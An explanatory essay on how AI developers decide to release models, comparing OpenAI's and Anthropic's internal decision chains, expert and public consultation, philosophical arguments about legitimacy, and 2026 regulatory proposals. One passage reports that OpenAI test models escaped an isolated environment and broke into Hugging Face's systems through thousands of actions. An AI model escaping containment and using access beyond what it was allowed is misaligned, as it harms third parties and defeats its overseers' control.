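# Public input and expert consultation in AI developers' decisions to release models

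## How an AI developer decides to release a model, and whom it may ask

A release decision is a developer's choice of whether, when, to whom and in what form to make an AI model available. The company that trained the model nearly always makes that choice itself. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, pointed out that no standards body exists to define a responsible release, and that developers, who probably know their systems best, rarely employ all the kinds of experts needed to foresee a system's effects. Developers have tried to make up for this by consulting academics, security testers, partner firms, users and occasionally a sample of the public. Afterwards, they often say that society had a part in the decision. How much that claim means depends largely on who made the final decision and whom they consulted first.

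### From internal use to downloadable weights

An AI developer usually has several options for releasing a model. It can keep the model for its own staff, open it to a few partners, run it as a service, or publish the model's weights, which are the numbers the model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

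| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | It can switch the model off |
| Selected partners | Organisations or researchers of its choosing | It can end their access, provided the weights stay on its own servers |
| Hosted service | Customers or the general public | It can restrict or withdraw the service, but cannot recall what users have already made with it |
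| Downloadable weights | Anyone who obtains a copy | Very little, since copies stay in circulation |

Solaiman used generative AI systems that developers publicised between 2018 and 2022 to draw a finer scale of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and people use it through a simple chat or image window. An API lets other people's software send requests to the model, and sometimes allows further training, while the developer can still log activity and cap the volume. A fully open release includes the training data, code and documentation as well as the weights. Outsiders can audit and study more open systems more thoroughly, but developers have less control over misuse. Staged release fits the scale slightly awkwardly because it involves moving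 through the other levels. The developer widens availability in steps and observes the effects between them, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

How far a developer can reverse a release depends on where the model's weights are. While they stay on its own servers, it can cut off one customer or all of them. Once it shares them, even with a short list of approved researchers, it depends on every recipient not to pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI launched a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them twelve days after the launch. The timing of outside advice therefore matters too. Critics may still persuade a company to change or withdraw a hosted model a month after launch, but once the weights are out, they can hope to influence only the next model.

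A model can affect people outside the company that developed it even before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped an isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, OpenAI treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It also says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because there was not enough time to meet its safety standards.

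Publishing a model does not mean that everyone can use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, meaning whether a component is available at all, from access, meaning whether people can use it in practice. Access depends on resources (computing power and money), technical usability, and what the paper calls utility, such as whether the model works in the user's language. Meta offered the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for download, but running the model locally took at least eight specialised Nvidia processors, which *Beyond Release* priced at $200,000 or more, excluding servers. GPT-4 had closed weights, but its users needed no such hardware because OpenAI hosted the model. These figures date from early 2025, and smaller models distilled from large ones can run on a personal computer. A developer that asks outsiders only whether to release a model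 therefore does not ask about its price, interface or languages, which help determine who benefits and who could do harm.

### The chain of decision at OpenAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sets out its written procedure in its *Preparedness Framework*. This safety framework contains the company's published rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards, and who inside the company decides. The April 2025 version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not track persuasion, for instance, which OpenAI handles through usage rules and other policies. The procedure applies to every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, and it can apply again when OpenAI significantly changes the terms of an existing deployment, for example by releasing the weights.

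OpenAI's process begins with automated tests of what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms. The group judges whether the model has reached a "High" level of capability, at which it would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, or a "Critical" level, at which it could open a new route with no ready precedent. If the evidence is limited, the group can call for deeper study. A Safeguards Report then describes how severe harm could occur, what protections OpenAI plans, how well they work and what risk remains. After reading this report, the group can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or propose stronger safeguards or different deployment conditions.

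The group only makes a recommendation, however. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and, under the 2025 framework, can review decisions and demand information. The board can reverse a decision if necessary.

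The committee's power looks firmer in an agreement that OpenAI signed in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests). California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, set terms for not objecting to the change. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and OpenAI must give the committee a contractual "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even if the risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

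In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) had already described the committee's authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The memorandum turned that authority into a promise to a state official, and the nonprofit must notify the official before materially changing it.

The framework and the memorandum do not fully match. A power to reverse decisions lets a release go ahead unless somebody intervenes, whereas an approval right would normally require the company to wait for approval. It is hard to tell from outside which better describes the practice. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain were still asking OpenAI to disclose the contractual language and to explain what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. Their report quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, who testified at the trial of Musk v. Altman that the committee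 had formally requested a delay twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for data before "final review" had led to a model being delayed. The committee therefore evidently examines at least some models before launch and has used its authority, though the details of when and why are not public.

Later documents have not made this clearer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 text for details of deployment governance. In August the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated a model at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. The 2025 text had said that the company expected to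 update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's November post says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee.

The attorneys general also tried to separate the committee from the business. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among Delaware's conditions that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, would not sit on the company's board. For most of that year, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

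### The chain of decision at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, and it listed its shares in November 2026. Unusually, it has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Stokel-Walker, the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so they control the election of the other three.

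The trust's majority may be weaker than that count suggests. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a secondhand account, says the trust elects three directors outright but only nominates the seventh. That director would need the consent of a nominating committee that the founders expect to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic is putting Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on that committee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

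If the trustees thought a release too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected to overrule management before the launch date, or replace them with directors who would. The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, because their authority works through the make-up of the board. A vacant seat could also leave them short of votes. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found that in October 2026, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break a tie. Power over appointments can also fail when it is used. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and pressure from investors.

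Anthropic's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a given model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer such questions to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, which had two members when the company filed. Anthropic's rules on dangerous capabilities are in a separate safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a company policy of that sort can assign tasks to executives without giving anybody a legal right to overrule them. OpenAI's structure leaves many questions unresolved, but it gives a named committee written power to halt a particular release.

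### Whom the company may ask

Everyone in these chains works for the developer or sits on one of its governing bodies. Their discussions among themselves about whether to release a model are internal deliberation. This includes discussions within OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, even if its chair is independent.

Expert consultation means asking people outside the company for their specialist knowledge, with or without giving them power over the outcome. OpenAI's procedure allows for it at several points, but never automatically. The advisory group "may opt" to get independent opinions on the evidence, for example from people who know biology but not AI. The company commits to working with external evaluators, organisations that test a model and report on its risks, if it judges that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if outside testing is available and feasible. Under the Frontier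 Governance Framework, OpenAI "may solicit" input from experts and "other stakeholders", and the latter phrase is the closest that framework comes to including the general public before a launch. In the 2025 framework's section on external participation, the public is only an audience for the test results and reasoning that OpenAI promises to publish for major deployments.

Public participation is a process in which members of the public have some real influence on the decision. Public input is a broader term for any views a company collects from members of the public, even if nobody at the company reads them.

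Internal consultation, expert review and public input are easily confused. Larkfield, an imaginary developer, is deciding whether to offer a hosted model that can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech. Its social-impact team might spend two weeks collecting concerns from colleagues in eleven countries and write a memo for the chief executive. Alternatively, the company might lend the model to four fraud investigators and a linguist, who send back reports. Or it might promise to cancel the launch if most of 2,000 randomly chosen adults object, and then find that most don't. In all three cases, Larkfield releases the model on the same day and writes in its announcement that "we sought societal input".

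A reader who thinks Larkfield means the survey, when it means the memo, will be wrong about who weighed the risk. Even so, nobody at Larkfield has lied. The colleagues are members of society, the investigators know one of society's problems very well, and the 2,000 adults are a fair sample of society.

### Two neighbouring decisions

Even a full account of whom a company consulted can mislead if the company asked them about something other than whether to release the model. It might have asked how the model should behave, including what it refuses, how it handles politics and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI sets out its answers to these questions in its Model Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Anthropic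 has a written "constitution" for a similar purpose. Behaviour does bear on release in one way, because the safeguards that OpenAI's advisory group assesses include how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests. Still, somebody could have firm views on how Larkfield's model should respond to a request for a politician's voice and also think that Larkfield should never release the model. If Larkfield asked that person only about the politician's voice, they would end up contributing to a release they oppose.

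The other question is what the law should require. Law already shapes how developers decide on releases. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in it undertakes to document why it finds a model's remaining risks acceptable. A statute can require developers to test, report or hold back, but within those limits a company still has to choose whether to release a given model, to whom and when. A person's view of how strict the law should be doesn't determine whether they think a particular release is sensible or reckless, so Larkfield cannot learn from a poll on regulation what respondents think about copying voices.

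## Whether a private company needs the public's say before releasing a model

A developer can release a model legally and still face the objection that the decision wasn't its to make. This objection is about legitimacy, the standing to make a decision that others have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. Developers often respond by citing something else, such as their compliance with the law, the public's trust in them, or earlier launches that went well. A release can have legitimacy, legality, public trust, or a good outcome without having the other three.

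Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary company with the voice-copying model, launches it in a country that has no law on copied voices. The launch is legal, but the chief executive decides alone, most people distrust the company, and telephone fraud doubles. Suppose instead that Larkfield commits a crime by forging its test results. The public believes the results and trusts the company, but people would reject its authority to decide if they knew about the forgery, and the model again does a lot of harm. A release can also have good results without legality, authority or trust. A thief might post the model's weights online, and researchers might happen to use them to build a detector that halves telephone fraud.

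Legitimacy is harder to isolate. Imagine that a regulator answerable to an elected parliament holds open hearings on Larkfield's model, publishes its reasons and approves the launch. It posts the official notice a day late, so a court later rules the approval void. By then a false rumour of bribery has turned the public against the decision, and fraud has risen. People who opposed the launch still had good reason to treat the regulator as the right body to decide, because the late notice didn't change the evidence it heard or whom it answers to. A strict lawyer might object that a void approval has no standing at all.

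### The argument for a public say

The case for giving the public a say has three premises:

1. Releasing a powerful model imposes risks and changes on people who never agreed to them, including people who never use it.
2. People whom a decision seriously affects should have a say in it, or the decision-maker should be answerable to them.
3. Neither buying the product nor existing law gives them this.

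If all three premises are true, a developer that releases such a model on its own authority lacks legitimacy, even if the release is lawful and goes well. Because the second premise contains an "or", a licensing agency that answers to a parliament would satisfy it without a public survey. So the argument shows that developers shouldn't have the final say unless the public has some power over them, but not that they must consult the public.

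### Who bears the risk

Non-users are the clearest case of people who never agreed. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, calls them indirect stakeholders, people who may never use a system but are affected by others using it. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of a school year, students were direct stakeholders and their teachers were often indirect ones. OpenAI invited feedback, but its interface let users do little more than approve or disapprove of an answer and suggest a better one. Users could not object to the timing of the launch through it, and teachers without accounts could not use it at all. Cooper argues that a small group of expert developers cannot foresee the risks across so many professions, let alone speak for the people in them.

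Some people don't know that AI has affected them. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes evidence of people using AI to scan faces in public places without consent and to make sexualised fake images of women and girls, who need not have used AI themselves.

The argument requires only that the release puts other people at risk, which can be true even if a third party commits the crime. Larkfield could reply that it has copied nobody's voice and that the fraudsters are to blame, but both points can be true without affecting the argument. A better reply is that almost everything puts strangers at some risk, including driving to the shops, and nobody thinks drivers need permission for each trip. This is why the second premise covers only people whom a decision *seriously* affects. A model that OpenAI itself places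 at its "High" level, which implies a greater risk of severe harm, would almost certainly qualify, while a slightly better autocomplete would not. The argument therefore covers fairly few models, and developers' own tests already identify many of them.

Withholding a model also affects people who never agreed to the decision. If a model could speed up the search for a treatment, delaying its release harms patients who had no say. The argument therefore applies to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as well as to its launches. Most moral traditions hold, in some form, that failing to help people is less serious than endangering them. This makes the patients' claim weaker than the fraud victims' claim, but doesn't remove it.

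A company deciding whether to release a model must weigh the harms against the benefits. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Altman may well be right that the benefits justify the harms, but how much harm to accept is a value judgement, so his knowledge of the technology gives him no special claim to decide it.

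### Why being affected might give people a claim

Philosophers call the idea behind the second premise the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) is an influential discussion of it. Goodin starts by pointing out that a democracy cannot decide by vote who gets to vote, because it would first have to know whose votes to count. The group has to be defined some other way, and he thinks the best way is by shared interests. People belong in a decision together because it affects all of them.

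Goodin then takes the principle further than many of its supporters would like. Who is affected depends on which option is chosen and on which options were considered. The group should therefore include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, not just those whom the actual decision affects. On almost any question, that is nearly everyone. Applied to a hosted model with users worldwide, the principle would give a fisherman in Ghana a vote on a launch in San Francisco. Goodin recognizes that this is impractical and discusses fallbacks, including compensation for outsiders harmed by a decision they had no part in.

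The principle also seems to give too many people a say in some everyday cases. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined four men proposing marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but none of them has a claim to a vote on it. The usual reply is that the rejected men never had a right to what they lose. That reply doesn't apply to a pensioner whose savings are stolen by a scammer using a copied voice, because the savings were hers.

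This reply saves the principle only by narrowing it to effects on things people already have a claim to, such as their safety, property and privacy. A translator who loses customers to a new model is then in much the same position as the rejected men, unless people have a claim to their livelihoods that competitors must respect. The first premise included both "risks and changes", but on this narrower reading the argument rests mostly on the risks. The economic changes may still call for a public response, but that could come through tax and employment law, without giving anyone a claim over the release itself.

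Philip Pettit's account of domination also supports the premise. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argues that people are unfree when somebody can interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who lives at the master's mercy even if he never receives a harsh order. Similarly, an AI developer's good record doesn't answer the complaint, because the public still depends on the company's continued good intentions. Pettit thinks that ending domination requires giving the people subject to power control over it, so that they can contest how others use it and force a change. They can do this through courts, regulators and elections, so Pettit's view, like Goodin's fallbacks, doesn't require a vote on each release.

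Launching a product may not be interference in Pettit's sense. Larkfield gives nobody orders, and people can usually ignore a product. The charge of domination fits better once people depend on a model that its developer can change or withdraw. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, an open letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to this kind of dependence. It appeared after the US government and Anthropic had both restricted access to frontier models within two weeks. Anthropic had placed limits on developers using its model Claude Fable 5 to build competing language models. The letter describes businesses and governments hurrying to find AI that nobody else can switch off.

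Letting people download a model's weights would make them less dependent on the developer, but it is also the hardest kind of release to reverse if the model turns out to be dangerous. Someone who worries mainly about domination may therefore want developers to publish weights that someone who worries mainly about imposed risk wants them to keep. Both can agree that the developer shouldn't be the only one to decide, even if they disagree about the release itself.

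### More participation or better institutions

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich agrees that AI should be under democratic control, but thinks that having more people take part in more decisions about it is a poor way to achieve this. He argues that the demand for legitimacy applies properly to political authority, as when a state coerces its citizens, and not to AI as such. He thinks that wider participation would duplicate what existing institutions do, and that the time and money it takes would themselves produce injustices. Participants can also be morally short-sighted and overlook problems that a good institution would catch. He doubts that participation would remedy the injustices that lead people to ask for it. He would prefer to make the agencies and officials who carry out collective decisions more democratic.

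Much of Himmelreich's position is compatible with the argument from imposed risk. An agency of the kind he wants would be an answerable decision-maker, so building one would meet the second premise. His point about costs is also a fair warning to a company that plans to survey the public before every minor update. His position conflicts with the argument mainly over whether a private company needs legitimacy at all. Pettit would reply that power over others needs control whoever holds it, and that a company can dominate people without being a state. That reply is strongest for a developer whose models many people depend on, or whose mistakes could hurt many people at once, and fairly weak for a start-up with a transcription tool.

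A company's consultation may well be redundant if a public body can already examine a dangerous release and stop it, but the objection that it duplicates public oversight does not apply if no public body has that power.

People mean different things by "democratising" AI, which has confused these debates. *Democratising AI: Multiple Meanings, Goals, and Methods* (2023), by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, distinguishes four meanings: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or influence decisions about it. These goals can conflict. Stability AI's plan to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion was going to let many more people use and modify the model, but one company had made that choice for everyone, including people whose likenesses others might fake. Seger and colleagues therefore reject equating wider access with democratisation. They give the most importance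 to the governance of AI, through which people can weigh conflicts over use, development and profit.

Supporters of open release might reply that access is itself a form of power, and a more dependable one than a seat on a committee, because no committee can take back a copy that somebody has downloaded. This is true for the people who download the model, but it gives no power to those who would have preferred that nobody had it. Larkfield therefore cannot use later download counts to show that the public chose to release its voice model.

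### What customers, competitors and courts can do

Carmakers, airlines and drug companies also put strangers at risk, and none of them holds a public vote before a launch. It would be odd to hold AI companies to a stricter standard without a reason. But a drug company normally needs an agency's approval before it can sell a new medicine, and a new type of airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. The comparison therefore weakens the case for a vote on each model, but not the case for a decision-maker who answers to the public. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected to this sort of approval. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his comparison to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Sacks' complaint is about whether approval would work well. A slow or clumsy agency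 can still be answerable to the public, though it may delay useful models.

Customers can leave a developer they think is reckless, which gives it a commercial reason to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a broader "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's safety practices because good practices attract staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that after a few such messages the other companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, agrees that this effect is real, but he thinks Anthropic also draws its rivals into a race to build more powerful systems, and that its best practices are still far from adequate.

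Even if Amodei is right, the people with this influence are job applicants and customers. A pensioner who gets a scam call from an AI imitating her grandson's voice has no subscription to cancel, and she may be worse off because the product sells well.

A cautious developer can also lose ground to competitors. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was announcing that Anthropic would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares then rose 15.9% in a day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Investors evidently didn't punish this delay, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how much caution usually hurts a company,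 especially as the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and rumours of a mathematical breakthrough were circulating.

People harmed by a model may be able to sue, which comes close to Goodin's idea of compensating outsiders. Suing works best when the victim can identify who caused the harm and the defendant can pay. Neither is certain when a stranger has used a copied voice on the phone. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems, though those businesses often have less power and fewer resources to prevent harm. Lawsuits also usually come after the harm, so they can influence a company's next release but give people no say in the one that hurt them.

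### Who could stop a release in late 2026

The European Union has the broadest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask a developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a release in the European market, but developers don't need its approval before they launch, and recalling a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded would do little.

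Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter agrees to describe in its safety framework whether input from external actors, including governments, influences its decisions to proceed with a model, and if so, through what process. A company that takes no such input into account can meet this requirement by saying so. The code also calls for independent evaluators to examine the riskiest models in most cases, but this is expert consultation and gives the public no role.

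American states have mostly required disclosure. Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, large developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models when they deploy them and notify the state of serious incidents. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the act doesn't let officials block a launch. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* endorses state laws that make companies publish their safety practices, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

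California may go further. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Newsom had recently signed two bills, one setting up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems and the other a state registry of AI auditors. The shutdown power is still a proposal, and an emergency power would be of little use against a release whose harms build up slowly.

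The federal government, by contrast, has already intervened to restrict access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and the model underneath it, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including some of Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic said it had to disable both models for everyone. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with the company who said officials had given it 90 minutes. The article describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

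That episode shows that an outsider can stop a release, but it's a poor model of public control. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) noted that the country had no clear answer on who should make such a decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know that it was justified. Four months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described an administration framework that amounts to a licensing system in practice. The government had not published it, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered, and Larkfield might have to follow a rule that its customers were not allowed to read.

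The White House accord of September 2026, which leaders of the main AI companies signed with President Trump, leaves the companies to regulate themselves and creates no power to block a release. Trump called it "morally binding". Austin reports that he had earlier threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. A developer that held back a model under the accord could therefore have more reason to fear the government than one that released it.

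Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report from The Information that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has yet said what it could do to a company that ignored it. The plan is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves, but Austin notes that FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the new authority would have no such regulator above it. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but settled for this plan after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Even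 if the authority gets the power to block a launch, the developers will still fund it.

The British government's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). But the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, or to stop a launch if the company disregards its findings.

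The third premise was that existing law gives people neither a say nor a decision-maker who answers to them. This is too strong for Europe, where the Commission can act against a model, though it usually does so after launch and answers to voters only indirectly. The premise is close to true in Britain and under the state laws in force in America. The US federal government can clearly intervene, but its criteria are secret, so the public has little means of holding it to account for how it does so. Himmelreich's worry about duplicating existing institutions therefore carries some weight in Europe but little elsewhere.

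### Two proposals for a public power to block releases

*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, sets out how Britain might fill this gap. It argues that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". It identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment and weak safeguards for irreversible releases. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reports that developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models. The committee was concerned that each company sets its own threshold for what counts as unsafe and judges whether its own model has met it.

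Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks are acceptable, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. MPs want the government to introduce a bill in the next parliamentary session.

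This is close to the answerable decision-maker that the argument from imposed risk requires. The committee also says that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and with what right of challenge. The right of challenge matters most from Pettit's point of view, because it would let people contest a decision between elections. How much it would matter in practice depends on who could bring a challenge and whether they could do so before a launch. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham expressed the same general view when he told a parliamentary committee that elected governments serving the public must shape the future of AI. For now, though, he has asked companies to be transparent, which leaves them free to refuse.

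Amodei, who heads Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. In June 2026 he argued that governments should be able to block or reverse a deployment if outside assessments found unacceptable risks, as Axios reported. His essay of 30 November proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, limits on using AI to build its successors, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out the mandatory testing. The Associated Press quotes him in favour of blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the essay, adds that companies would remain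 liable for harm even if they followed the new rules.

Amodei, who heads a leading developer, has thus conceded that developers shouldn't be the final judges of their own releases. His reason is mainly practical. InfoCom reports his view that one company breaking a voluntary commitment is enough to endanger the public. He wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones, but Anthropic's own voluntary plan is to try a wait of only 14 days. The company may have good reasons to start small, since its competitors have promised no such wait, but a law would require them all to wait.

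The concession does not settle who would choose the capability thresholds and decide how much safety is enough. These are judgements about acceptable risk, which the Commons committee would give to ministers. If a statute left them to the licensed testers instead, developers would face an independent check but little democratic control.

Some critics doubt Amodei's motives. An analysis from Fudan University describes his June proposals as partly a way for Anthropic to build credibility and strengthen its market position. Amodei told critics in August that the company tries to design rules that burden frontier developers and favour smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it supports exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. A self-interested proposal can still be right, so the design of the exemptions is better evidence of the proposals' merit than Amodei's motives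 are. Others think he asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would do so. Casar disagrees with Amodei about what the law should permit, though both think the law should decide.

A harder problem for both proposals is that a government may use its power badly, or in some interest other than the public's. The June ban on Anthropic's models and the threats against companies that slowed down came from an elected administration. Elections give voters some control over how officials use such a power, but only loose control over any single release. National governments also cannot represent everyone at risk. The Commons committee acknowledges that most companies building the most advanced models are headquartered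 in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. Even if a British regulator kept Larkfield's model off the British market, fraudsters abroad could use it to phone British pensioners.

Neither proposal was law at the start of December 2026, so a developer with a model ready that month could not submit it for the kind of approval that MPs or Amodei proposed. On Himmelreich's view, the company should support such a law and accept its limits once it passes, and the company's own survey would be a poor substitute. But people the model could harm before then have the same claim to protection as people a later model could harm under the law. Until the law passes, any public control over the release will depend largely on what the company agrees to, and the company can always decide that its own staff have considered the matter well enough.

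## Whether a developer's internal deliberation can stand in for the public

A developer's staff usually know more about an unreleased model than anyone else, and many of them worry about what it could do to people outside the company. If they think hard about those people before a launch, it isn't obvious what asking the public would add. The argument that it would add nothing runs like this:

1. The purpose of public participation is to bring affected people's interests into a decision.
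2. Conscientious insiders can imagine those interests.
3. Conscientious insiders also want to weigh them fairly.
4. Participation would therefore add nothing that the insiders lack.

If a developer's internal deliberation can stand in for the public, Larkfield can skip its survey of 2,000 adults about the voice-copying model, provided its staff are decent people with some imagination.

### Deliberating on other people's behalf

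The best philosophical support for letting a developer's internal deliberation stand in for the public comes from Robert Goodin's article "Democratic Deliberation Within" (2000). Deliberative democrats think people should exchange reasons before they decide something together, but Goodin points out that millions of people can't hold a conversation. Ralston's *Dewey and Goodin on the Value of Monological Deliberation* (2010) summarises his objections to the two usual solutions. A small group could deliberate for everyone, but nothing guarantees that it would reach the same conclusion as the whole population. Or everybody could speak freely in public while officials decide, which gives "everyone a voice but no one a hearing".

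In *Reflective Democracy* (2003), Goodin proposes an alternative in which each person does much of the deliberating internally, by weighing reasons and imagining what people they have heard or read about would say about a proposal. He also claims that this has a practical advantage over conversation, because someone reflecting alone can compare several points of view at once, whereas only one person can speak at a time in a conversation.

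Larkfield's chief executive could do this in an afternoon by imagining what a pensioner, a bank clerk and a man who has lost his voice to cancer would each think of the launch. But Goodin proposed internal deliberation as a complement to external deliberation within existing democratic institutions, where citizens vote after they reflect. If the chief executive goes straight from reflection to launch, the people she imagined never get the chance to tell her that she imagined them wrongly. And if there are too many people to hear, there are also too many to imagine, so she has to choose which ones to think about.

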